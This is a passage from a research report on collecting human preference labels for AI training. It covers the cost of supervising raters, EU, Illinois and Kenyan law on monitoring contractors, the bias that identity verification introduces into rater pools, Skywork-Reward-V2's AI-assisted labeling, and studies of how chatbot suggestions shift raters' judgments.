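| Time tracker, nobody reviews screenshots | $0.08 | under 1 cent |
| Reviewing six screenshots an hour | $0.17 | 1.4 cents |
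| One supervisor watching ten raters by video | $2 | 17 cents |
| Room at $5 per desk, one supervisor for ten raters | $7 | 58 cents |
| Live call with one supervisor per rater | $20 | $1.67 |

Rating NVIDIA's dataset would take 10,100 hours at five minutes per rating. Supervising that work by video would add about $20,000 in groups of ten, or about $202,000 in individual calls. Group supervision is affordable, but one person watching ten raters will miss a lot.

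Supervising a sample may be better value than supervising everyone. A developer could randomly assign some raters to a supervised room and count how often each group picks the same answer as a leading chatbot. If supervised raters match it at a rate h and the others at a rate m, and copiers always match it, the share of copied labels among the unsupervised raters is:

s = (m − h) / (1 − h)

If supervised raters match the chatbot 65% of the time and unsupervised raters match it 68.5% of the time, about 10% of the unsupervised labels are copied. With 5,000 labels from each group, that estimate would have a margin of error of at least five percentage points either way. The supervised labels would take 417 hours and add about $2,900 in room and supervision costs. The estimate will be too low if raters use a different chatbot from the developer's, or if some supervised raters cheat. However, this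 method doesn't require any written text or filming raters at home.

### Three raters and one vendor

If a vendor has independent contractors in Germany, Illinois and Kenya and wants to log their keystrokes, take screenshots and check their faces every week, the strictest rules apply to those in Germany.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms that organize paid work performed in the EU, wherever the company is based, and its preamble mentions crowdwork. To count as a platform, a company must use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A vendor that logs keystrokes meets this condition. The rules still apply when a platform hires through a subcontractor. They don't cover someone in Nairobi who rents a German's account, because the work takes place in Kenya.

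Some of the directive's protections are only for people who are employees in fact, whatever their contract calls them. The limits on personal data also protect the genuinely self-employed, and they apply from the start of recruitment. Platforms may not use automated systems to:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process data about private conversations
- collect data when the person isn't working or offering to work
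- predict whether someone will exercise rights such as joining a union
- infer characteristics such as ethnicity, health, disability or political opinions
- identify someone by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's.

A vendor can log a German rater's keystrokes during work, but it can't use them to judge whether the rater is stressed. Webcam software that scores a rater's mood would also be illegal. Screenshots and logs of pasted text are riskier than page logs because both can capture a private chat from another window.

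Under the biometric rule, the vendor may check a rater's face against that rater's own earlier picture, if data protection law otherwise allows it. It may not search everyone's pictures for a banned person who has come back or a rater with two accounts, even though finding duplicate accounts is one of the main reasons to check identity. The same limits probably apply to typing rhythm when it is distinctive enough to identify someone.

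### Who decides on a dismissal

Under the directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system contributed to the decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. This also applies when a platform refuses to pay for work. The worker can talk to a trained contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

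Some self-employed people lose the right to an explanation and review because separate EU rules cover them as "business users". Those rules apply to people who sell to consumers through a platform, so a rater whose work goes to an AI company probably keeps the right.

Platforms must also tell workers in advance what their systems monitor, who receives the data, the main factors in automated decisions, and the grounds for closing an account. OpenAI's reviewers had to keep all detection methods secret, which conflicts with this requirement. A vendor could presumably disclose that it uses trap questions without revealing which ones. It could also argue that no automated system was involved if a reviewer judged the work alone, but that would be hard to defend if a flagged screenshot had started the review.

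The directive requires human overseers to have the training and authority to override the software, because human review does little to protect workers if the reviewer just approves what the software suggests. Mistakes seem to be common in other platform work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those had later been cleared.

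### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments will weaken existing labor laws in the process.

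Simet and Bacciarelli report that Germany was one of eight countries that had not published even a draft law the day before the deadline. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had called on the government to produce one. An EU directive binds governments, so a rater generally can't enforce it directly against a private company until national law implements it, though courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can. A rater in Milan should therefore have better protection today than one in Munich doing the same task.

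### Necessity, consent and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects raters in Germany, whether they are contractors or employees. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for collecting personal data and may collect only what its purpose requires.

In December 2024, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance of its employees. The company's monitoring software counted 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use as inactivity, Lewis Silkin (2025) reports, and Mondaq says this could affect employees' pay. The software also took regular screenshots and timed visits to websites that the company had classed as productive or unproductive. CNIL found that it collected more data than its purpose justified, according to Hogan Lovells. The fine also covered cameras that continuously recorded images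 and sound in the office, so it doesn't show what the penalty for screenshots alone would be.

Inactivity is an even worse measure for raters than for office staff. A typical comparison in NVIDIA's dataset takes roughly four minutes to read, and someone reading carefully may barely touch the keyboard or mouse.

The vendor could argue that it has a stronger case than the real estate company, because it sells human judgments and has to know that people made them. A regulator would probably ask whether something less intrusive would do, such as a log of the task page or a supervised sample. The vendor could fairly reply that page logs miss much of the copying. But raters can easily avoid screenshots by using a phone, which makes it hard to argue that screenshots are necessary.

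In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to consider keystroke records and screenshots that an employer had used to dismiss a web developer for private activity at work. The employer had secretly recorded everything he typed and taken regular screenshots, and the court excluded the records because the employer had no specific grounds for suspicion before it began. A vendor is in a better position if it tells raters about its logging, and better still if it logs only the task page.

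Asking raters to click "I agree" won't solve the problem. According to the directive's preamble, platforms should not rely on consent to process workers' data, because people who need the work often can't refuse. This makes face checks harder to justify legally, since the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and explicit consent is the obvious one. The vendor could reduce the risk by offering a short video call in which a person compares the rater's face with their document, because this doesn't create a biometric template.

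The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A vendor that automatically closed accounts when a text detector's score passed a threshold would take a similar risk, and the score might be less reliable than the vendor thinks.

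### Illinois and Kenya

Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to publish a schedule for deleting biometric data, tell people in writing what it collects and why, and get a written release before scanning their faces. The law protects contractors as well as employees. Its definition of biometric data includes scans of face geometry but doesn't mention typing rhythm, and ordinary screenshots fall outside it.

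The Illinois law exposes vendors to large claims because people can sue without proving harm. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If the vendor checked 1,000 Illinois raters' faces without a release, it could owe $1 million for negligence alone. Before a 2024 amendment, each scan could count as a separate violation, so six weekly checks might have cost $6 million. An electronic signature now counts as a release, which makes compliance cheap. Unlike EU law, the Illinois law allows an employer to make signing a condition of the job, so raters get notice and a right to sue but have little choice about signing.

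Like the GDPR, Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, treats biometric data as sensitive, and limits fully automated decisions. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in return for iris scans, to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The court objected that Worldcoin had obtained consent through payment and had not done a proper impact assessment. A rater who must accept face scans to get work could make a similar argument about consent. But the regulator can fine a company at most five million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, which is unlikely to deter a large vendor.

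The International Labour Organization has also adopted a treaty on platform work. It could eventually give Kenyan raters rights closer to those in the EU directive, but only if Kenya ratifies and enforces it.

### The cases against Mercor

Contractors have started to challenge monitoring in court. Some of the claims in the class actions filed against Mercor after its data breach concern what the company did before the breach. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that plaintiffs allege Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. The Jerusalem Post reports that Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

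In a case study relevant to one of these allegations, Insightful advertises that its software gives both Mercor and its AI lab clients "visibility into what workers are doing". This suggests that clients see some monitoring data, but it doesn't show that they see screenshots or that sharing the data is illegal. Whether sharing it is legal may depend largely on what contractors agreed to when they installed the program.

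### Contractors, employees and control

Independent contractors therefore have considerable protection for their personal data in all three places, but they usually lack employment protections, including a minimum wage, sick pay and the right to challenge an unfair dismissal.

Heavy monitoring can weaken a company's claim that its raters are contractors. Under the Platform Work Directive, if there is evidence that a platform directs and controls someone's work, that person is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Automated monitoring is among the facts authorities should consider. A vendor that times raters to the second, questions their pauses and docks their pay would struggle to argue that they work independently. Losing that argument can be expensive. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from the delivery company Glovo,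 whose riders Spain's Supreme Court found to be employees in 2020.

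## Who remains in the rater pool after verification

Many people leave or never apply when work is monitored, so a developer that verifies its raters collects preferences from people who have the right documents and equipment, pass the checks and don't mind being watched. Nobody seems to have measured how verification changes a pool of preference raters, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. Refusal rates are probably higher in surveys than in preference rating, because survey participants lose only a few dollars by refusing, while raters could lose weeks of paid work. The same kinds of people may refuse in both settings, though.

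### What each requirement filters out

A document check removes people who have no current passport or ID card. A list of supported countries removes everyone who lives elsewhere, and an English test removes people who write English badly but could judge an answer well. Requiring a bachelor's degree removes about three in five American adults over 25, which matters much more when raters decide how warm a chatbot should sound than when they check proofs.

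Monitoring software often needs a desktop computer. In YouGov's *Attention check placement and formatting*, 61% of respondents used a mobile device, and phone users were more likely to be young, poor or less educated. Many mobile respondents presumably also own a computer, so requiring one would exclude far fewer than 61%. Browser requirements can narrow the pool further. GESIS, a German social science institute, could invite people to a web-tracking study only if they used a desktop and one of three browsers.

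A webcam check may also require a quiet room. *Measuring Stress, Socialization, and Smoking Behaviors*, a study of LGBTQ adolescents, encouraged participants to sit somewhere private, wear headphones and turn the computer to face a wall. Many raters probably look after children at home and may not be able to do this. A survey of more than 5,000 data workers on European platforms, described in WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, found that many were highly educated and that they were often migrants or people caring for relatives.

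People who refuse to be watched may also have different preferences. Breslin (2024) reports that smartphone tracking deters people with stronger security concerns, and found that refusals biased the results of a study that tracked people's finances. Raters who accept close monitoring may be unusually relaxed about privacy, and a chatbot trained on their choices may give similarly relaxed advice about it.

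Little public information exists about who current raters are. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of American data workers, 52% were women, 80% were White, 10% Hispanic and 8% Black. The US population is about 20% Hispanic and 14% Black. Respondents were recruited through social media and workers' own networks, so they may not represent the workforce, and the survey can't show whether verification caused the difference from the US population.

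### Asking for a name and address

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of removing fake respondents from a survey of 11,114 American adults that the Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. For one of them, an identity check, Pew asked respondents for their name and home address and looked them up in a commercial voter list. Only 49% agreed, and Pew found a match for 73% of those, so the check would have kept 36% of the sample.

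Verification mostly removed the wrong people. Of those who agreed to give their details, 12% said yes to ten or more of the survey's 15 yes-or-no questions, compared with 3% of those who refused. Hardly anyone who answers truthfully would say yes that often. People who say yes to everything evidently also said yes when asked for their details, and some of them then matched a real voter, though perhaps with someone else's details.

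The table compares the identity check with trap questions (such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station) and an automated screening service from CloudResearch. Inattentive people tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so a large advantage for the first answer suggests inattention.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated screening | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
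| Share of sample kept | 100% | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| Said yes to ten or more questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of the first answer | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

A vendor's identity check would probably work better than Pew's, because a passport and selfie are harder to fake than an address and raters have more reason to provide them. But people who trade accounts for a living expect such checks and prepare for them, and honest people with other options may leave rather than complete them.

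### Asking for a video call

In *Dynamics of Participating in Video Survey Interviews*, Hupp, Conrad and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a live video interview, an interview with prerecorded questions or an ordinary text survey. In a panel whose members usually take web surveys, 80% of those invited completed the text survey, 29.5% the prerecorded interview and 1.4% the live one, although the live interview paid $20 and the others $5. In a panel used to attending clinical research appointments, 74% completed the live interview. Familiarity seems to matter a great deal, so a developer that makes video calls a routine part of the job might lose far fewer raters.

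The fieldwork ended in March 2020, before video calls became a habit for many people. In a 2022 experiment described in *Investigating Live Video Interviewing in the Life in Australia™ Panel Survey* (Cornesse, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), 42% of panel members consented to a video interview. Of the consenting members who were invited to one, 43% completed it, compared with 73% of those invited to the panel's usual survey. Together, the two video figures imply that fewer than one in five members would have taken part. People with degrees and frequent internet users were more likely to consent, and so were older people, which the researchers hadn't expected. Women and people born overseas were less likely to consent.

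Those who appeared on video also gave more socially desirable answers on seven of nine measures, such as reporting more exercise and more support for multiculturalism. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and internet use, but everyone in the video group had volunteered for it, so other differences may remain. If being on video caused the difference, raters on a live call may choose the politer or more respectable of two answers, and supervision could change the labels given by raters who stay.

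Developers can underestimate how many people refuse verification if they count only those who quit after signing up. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) recruited Prolific users with an advertisement that said they would have to join a video call. Only eight participants (3.6%) finished the task and then missed the call. The author acknowledges that the sample probably didn't represent Prolific's users, since people unwilling to appear on video would not have signed up.

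Raters who are willing to be verified can still fail for technical reasons. In *Webcam Eye Tracking* (2022), 30.8% of 52 participants could not complete calibration. A face check needs much less precision, so it should fail less often, but raters with old laptops or poor lighting will still have more trouble than others.

### Honest people who fail the checks

Stemmer, Buck and colleagues (2026), in *Cost and Data Quality Impact of Fraud Mitigation in Online Research*, show how hard it is to count honest people who fail verification. In a study of people who experience hallucinations, they flagged 164 participants because of their network addresses and asked each one to show a document on a video call. Of these, 149 never replied, 12 missed the call they had arranged, and three proved who they were.

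At least 1.8% of the flagged participants were therefore genuine, but the share could be much higher. Someone who hears voices may well ignore an email about "suspicious activity" that asks them to appear on camera. The study's cost per eligible participant fell from $170 to $135 after the team tightened its procedures, but these figures can't account for the loss of genuine people whom the team mistook for frauds.

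In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of data workers had had their accounts suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker, who was suspended for three months until a manager stepped in, concluded that an automated system had flagged the account. The survey doesn't show how many suspensions were mistakes.

A wrongful rejection can also keep a rater out of later projects. If a project accepts only people with an approval rate above 98%, someone who has done 100 tasks can have at most one rejection. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of honest tasks, independently of each other, about 26% of honest raters with 100 tasks would have at least two rejections and be excluded. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of tasks by second-language raters, perhaps because their phrasing looks artificial, about 60% of those raters would be excluded.

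Bans on translation and grammar tools burden people with dyslexia as well as second-language raters. Raters who obey the bans may write worse explanations and lose work as a result. Disabled raters could be a large group, since 34% of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a disability. Only three of 42 said their employer had made an adjustment for them. Dictating text produces few keystrokes, so it can look like pasting. Spoken instructions make copying harder, but Rilla and colleagues warn that such instructions may exclude people with hearing impairments or limited command of the language.

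The evidence is mixed on whether removing people who fail attention checks biases the sample. Rettig and Blom (2024) found that attention varied with age, gender, education and device in a panel representative of Germany, and concluded that removing inattentive people would probably bias the sample. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* found that only age and race were consistently related to passing its checks, and that both relationships were modest.

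Changes in a pool's demographics can also be misleading. The share of respondents flagged by Pew's trap questions was 22 percentage points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among White people. Mercer thinks many who claimed to be Hispanic weren't, because fake respondents often say they belong to groups that researchers want. A vendor that loses many raters listed as Hispanic after a check may therefore have lost few who are actually Hispanic.

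The closest evidence for preference data comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who removed inconsistent raters and found that this reversed nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harmfulness. This shows how much the verdicts depend on which raters stay, but not which verdicts were better.

### When verification distorts as much as copying

Suppose one group makes up 70% of a rater pool and prefers answer A 60% of the time, while a second group makes up the other 30% and prefers A 30% of the time. The whole pool then prefers A 51% of the time.

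Then 5% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one leave because of verification. The smaller group's share of the pool falls from 30% to 21.3%, and the share of labels favoring A rises to 53.6%. Without verification, if 10% of the labels had come from a model that favors A 80% of the time, that share would have been 53.9%.

| Situation | Labels favoring A |
|---|---|
| All the raters, no model labels | 51.0% |
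| No verification, 10% model labels | 53.9% |
| Verification that removes every model label | 53.6% |
| Verification that removes half the model labels | 55.2% |

A perfect check hardly improves the result, and a check that catches only half the copiers makes it worse than no check. These shifts are small, but they can change the winner of a close comparison. If both groups liked A two percentage points less, the full pool would prefer B, while the verified pool would prefer A.

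The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The distortion from losing raters is:

fall in the smaller group's share × difference between the groups' preferences

Here that is 8.7 percentage points × 0.3, or 2.6 points. If the two groups had the same preferences, losing raters would add noise but no bias. If verification drove away 15% of the smaller group instead of 40%, the figure for A would be only 51.7%. Verification is therefore safest where raters check facts, and riskiest where groups disagree and one is much more likely to leave.

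In Pew's survey, removing bad data made one estimate less accurate. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% in respondents' reported votes for the 2024 presidential election, which Trump won with about 50%. Screening with trap questions gave Harris a three-point lead, automated screening a six-point lead and the identity check a seven-point lead. Harris's supporters were apparently overrepresented among genuine respondents, and fake respondents had masked this by tending to say they had voted for the winner.

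### Repairs

Reweighting costs the least. In the example, the developer would count each remaining rater in the smaller group about 1.4 times and each in the larger group about 0.9 times. That brings the figure back to exactly 51%, provided the raters who left had the same preferences as those who stayed.

Raters who left may not have had the same preferences as those who stayed. Suppose the members of the smaller group who stayed prefer A 36% of the time, and those who left preferred it 21% of the time. Reweighting then gives an overall preference for A of 52.8%, and the error could not be detected from the remaining data. Pew reweighted each version of its sample by age, sex, education, ethnicity and region, and the identity check still made the data worse.

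Reweighting also works badly when few members of a group remain. If 95% of the smaller group left a pool of 1,000, each of the 15 who stayed would have to count as much as 19 members of the larger group, so a single impostor among them could considerably distort the results. The 680 remaining raters would give an estimate about as precise as one from 148 equally weighted raters.

With quotas, the developer recruits until each group reaches its target. If 60% of a group accept verification, filling 300 places means approaching 500 people. Quotas avoid the extreme weights, but the recruits are still people willing to be verified. Reserving places for a group also gives impostors a reason to claim they belong to it.

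Offering several ways to verify helps people who lack a particular document. *The CONFIDENT study protocol* lets care workers choose among four ways to prove where they work. The study of LGBTQ adolescents accepted a school ID and included people whose name or gender expression differed from their document. But impostors can also choose the easiest option.

A human screener can also use judgment that software lacks. *Combating Fraudulent Participation*, a protocol for health research with American Indian and Alaska Native people living in cities, relies on phone calls. Staff accepted someone who had listed a major city as home but named one of its suburbs on the phone. They rejected another candidate after hearing someone in the background suggest cities. Calls take staff time, and a well-prepared impostor could still pass.

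People may also agree more readily when somebody explains the request in person. *Willingness of Online Panelists* (Revilla et al., 2019) cites a study in which consent to linking administrative records was 34 percentage points lower online than face to face. Some of that difference may arise because people find it harder to refuse an interviewer.

Lending equipment helps willing people who lack a computer, and it costs much less than supplying every rater with a laptop. It doesn't help those who have no private room or who object to being watched.

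The developer could also check some groups less strictly. Suppose it exempts the smaller group in the example, nobody leaves that group, and 10% of the group's labels still come from a model. The figure for A is then 52.2%, which is closer to the truth than the figure under full verification or none. But if copiers learn of the exemption and join that group until 30% of its labels come from a model, the figure rises to 55.3%.

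Checking a random sample is harder to exploit. *Protocol for a randomized trial*, for a study of depression treatments, invites about 20% of people recruited through a trusted registry, and everyone recruited elsewhere, to a five-minute video call. Anyone invited who doesn't book a call within two weeks is excluded and not paid. A developer could sample raters the same way but pay them for work already done and offer a phone call to anyone who won't appear on video.

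## Allowing AI help: the Skywork-Reward-V2 preference data

Many of the checks that drive raters away exist to enforce a ban on AI. A developer could instead let raters consult chatbots openly and make the raters responsible for the final choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI did this. The company's reward models beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks.

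### How the pipeline works

The team started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public collections. Language models had written the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of the comparisons.

Before a person judged a comparison, language models classified the task, estimated how objective and how controversial the choice was, listed the qualities a user would want, and wrote a guideline for choosing. The annotator checked and edited these notes, then picked the better answer. Annotators could use search engines and leading chatbots such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but could not rely entirely on a model. They had to use a search engine for fact-checking, and they had a model run any code.

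For objective comparisons, a model also labeled each answer correct or incorrect in advance. Annotators still read the answers but no longer had to question a chatbot themselves.

The first stage repeated this cycle eight times:

1. Train a reward model on labels made by language models.
2. Test it on the human-checked labels to find comparisons it gets wrong or is unsure about.
3. Search the remaining pool for similar comparisons, up to eight for each failure.
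4. Have several language models label these, after showing them similar comparisons with human-checked labels.
5. Add the new labels from people and models.

This produced about a million comparisons. The second stage involved no people. The team trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked labels alone. They then kept each remaining comparison if its existing label matched the gold model's choice and also the choice of either the best first-stage reward model or the language models. The final training set had 26 million comparisons.

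Fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and probably far fewer, went through full human checking. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the team's estimate of 10 to 70 cents per label, the labels cost between $8,000 and $84,000. Some of the paper's authors worked as annotators without pay.

### What the help added

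The best model trained on the 26 million comparisons averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which is almost nine times as large. The new model also scored much higher on the benchmark made from real votes in Chatbot Arena (77.3 against 64.2).

To isolate the human contribution, the team had the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each set.

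| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The model-written description as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full rules, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | +3.2 |

In a related test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1. People with tools therefore did much better than people or models alone. Reward models trained on the three sets before any checking already differed by up to 0.6, which could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2. However, the last step added search engines, chatbots and stricter rules at once, so how much the chatbots contributed is unknown.

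Over the full eight rounds, filtering with human guidance also scored higher than automatic filtering (79.0 against 74.2). Language models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

The benchmarks may overstate the quality of AI-assisted labels. Most of the benchmarks' own labels come from models or automatic checks, so a reward model can score well partly by matching other models' preferences. The team also trained a reward model on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes alone. It predicted Arena votes better than models trained on any other public dataset the team tried, probably in part because its training votes came from the same site. But it averaged only 61.7 across all the benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the model trained on the best public dataset.

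### The comparisons Skywork left out

Skywork's annotators worked on objective, uncontroversial comparisons first, and the team discarded a comparison if the annotator couldn't decide which answer was better. About three quarters of the data counted as objective. Information-seeking and coding made up 73%, and creative writing 4%. The project therefore shows that AI help can work where answers are mostly right or wrong, but it provides little evidence about contested values. A reward model can't learn that people disagree about a question if the developer has removed such questions from the data.

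Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. Another problem is that a model drafted them, so annotators read a model-written description of what users want before deciding for themselves.

The team later relabeled the human-checked comparisons in several ways. People working without language models matched the original labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. Language models combined with human curation matched 87% and 77%. The combined method's advantage may be overstated, because annotators had AI help when they made the original labels.

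### The case for permission

The best argument for allowing AI help is that it can make raters more accurate about facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Unaided raters from Prolific judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

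The researchers then gave raters nine kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Only search results with quoted evidence clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were more accurate than unaided raters if the AI was right and less accurate if it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the researchers used the AI's labels where it was confident and labels from evidence-assisted raters elsewhere.

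AI help became less useful as raters gained experience. In a later round, evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. The verdicts Skywork gave its annotators in advance carry the same risk, though the team didn't test whether wrong verdicts misled them.

AI can also help raters without suggesting a verdict. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a page that splits each answer into separate claims. Among 160 crowdworkers, the page raised the accuracy of preference feedback by an average of 5% and added 18 seconds per comparison.

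Permission also makes honest disclosure more likely, because raters who can use AI openly have less reason to lie about it. In the Prolific summarization experiment, a ban reduced admitted AI use far more than it reduced actual use. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend recording which tool people used, what kind of help it gave and how much they relied on it. Of the 120 researchers who told them when AI use by crowdworkers is acceptable, 50.8% described situations where it is partly acceptable and 11.7% said it never is.

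Finally, a developer that allows AI doesn't need to dismiss raters for using it. Honest raters would face fewer false accusations, and raters working in a second language could use translation tools without breaking a contract. The developer would still have to check for carelessness and fake identities.

### The case for a ban

The strongest argument for a ban is that raters' labels move toward any suggestion they see. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, people tagged quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Without suggestions, a majority of five annotators chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have proposed. When annotators saw GPT-4's tags, the figure was between 81 and 87%. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from four occurrences to 19, enough to change what a researcher would conclude about why people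 got vaccinated.

Labeling the suggestions as AI-generated didn't prevent this. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators chose also rose, from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the page had highlighted the tags in advance, so an agreement check would have scored the influenced labels higher.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, and the AI nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made people follow the AI less, but they still declined far less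 often than people without it. These were factual questions, but preference raters might likewise stop calling ties or rejecting both answers if a chatbot always names a winner.

Moral judgments can shift too:

- In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted accepted norms. An AI's answers with explanations influenced them about as much as those of a human majority.
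- In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterarguments. Nobody read counterarguments from a person, so the effect may not be specific to AI.
- *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used chatbots that favored either following moral rules or producing the best outcome. People who talked with one moved toward its view by about 0.7 standard deviations, which would put the average participant past roughly three quarters of the control group.

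These experiments used chatbots that argued for a position or gave unusual answers, so they probably overstate the effect of asking a chatbot which answer is better. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's choices when money was at stake, whereas a rater loses nothing by changing a label. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people are especially likely to make up answers on the spot when a question concerns values, which may be why moral labels are easy to shift.

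The influence can also last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that the shift in participants' values was still present at a two-week follow-up, although it didn't extend to how they would punish wrongdoing. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will return to their original views once it removes the suggestions.

Asking people to review suggestions carefully is only a partial remedy. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules. A bonus for the most accurate people made no difference. People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type the right figure after rejecting one. A developer that shows suggestions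 should therefore ask for a rationale whether the rater agrees or disagrees.

A ban doesn't remove the influence of AI either, because some raters will use it secretly. If 16% of raters consult a chatbot under a ban and 70% do so with permission, the ban leaves the data closer to people's own views. But allowing AI use lets the developer record which labels it affected and measure the change, which isn't possible when raters hide it.

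### Measuring the influence

A developer that lets raters use AI should save exactly what each rater saw, including any verdict the AI gave, its wording and when it appeared. Otherwise, the developer can't later separate labels made with AI help from the rest.

It can also collect an unaided judgment first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, showed annotators a model's output only after they had recorded their own judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' estimates before and after they saw an AI's recommendation to measure its influence. For every ten points the recommendation rose, their final estimates rose by 4.1 points, or 4.8 under time pressure, after allowing for their earlier estimates.

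Raters may rush the first judgment if they know that a chatbot's answer is coming. The developer could discourage this by ending some tasks after the first judgment, without saying in advance which ones. The evidence is mixed on how much time an unaided first judgment adds. Two annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) took about 50% longer when they labeled without a model's answers, but a model's suggestions saved no time in the much larger experiment on community conversations.

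The most reliable method is to withhold help from a random group of raters. Suppose each comparison pairs a cautious answer with a bolder one, and 60% of the labels favor caution. The developer asks a chatbot to judge the same comparisons, and it favors caution in 80% of them. If raters copied a share a of their labels from that chatbot, then:

observed share = (1 − a) × human share + a × model share

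The developer knows the observed share and the model share, but not a or the human share. The same data could mean any of these:

| Share of labels copied | Human share favoring caution |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 51.4% |
| 50% | 40.0% |

People might clearly prefer caution or boldness, and collecting another million labels the same way wouldn't show which. Self-reports of copying wouldn't either, unless they were accurate. If raters admitted copying 10% of their labels but had really copied 30%, the developer would overestimate the human share by more than six points.

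Now suppose the developer also collects 1,000 labels from randomly chosen raters without AI, and 51.4% favor caution. This estimates the human share directly, with a margin of error of about three points. The developer can then estimate how much raters copied:

a = (observed share − human share) / (model share − human share) = (60 − 51.4) / (80 − 51.4) = 30%

Given the margin of error in the human share, *a* could be between 22% and 37%. It is a rough measure, because raters may copy mainly on difficult comparisons or move only partway toward the chatbot's view. The estimate of the human share doesn't depend on how raters copy, which is why the unaided group is valuable.

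These raters must really work without AI, so a supervised room would be safest. At the earlier estimate of 58 cents per label, supervision would add $580 for 1,000 labels. The developer should also choose raters who haven't spent weeks reading the chatbot's verdicts.

The developer can then correct its results for a whole category of questions, though not for a single comparison with three labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human and AI labels as separate sources and defines bias as any difference between how people and the AI choose. A developer can use that approach only if it knows which labels came from people and which came from the AI.

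### A rule for each type of question

The evidence supports different rules for different questions.

| Type | Example | Help allowed before the choice |
|---|---|---|
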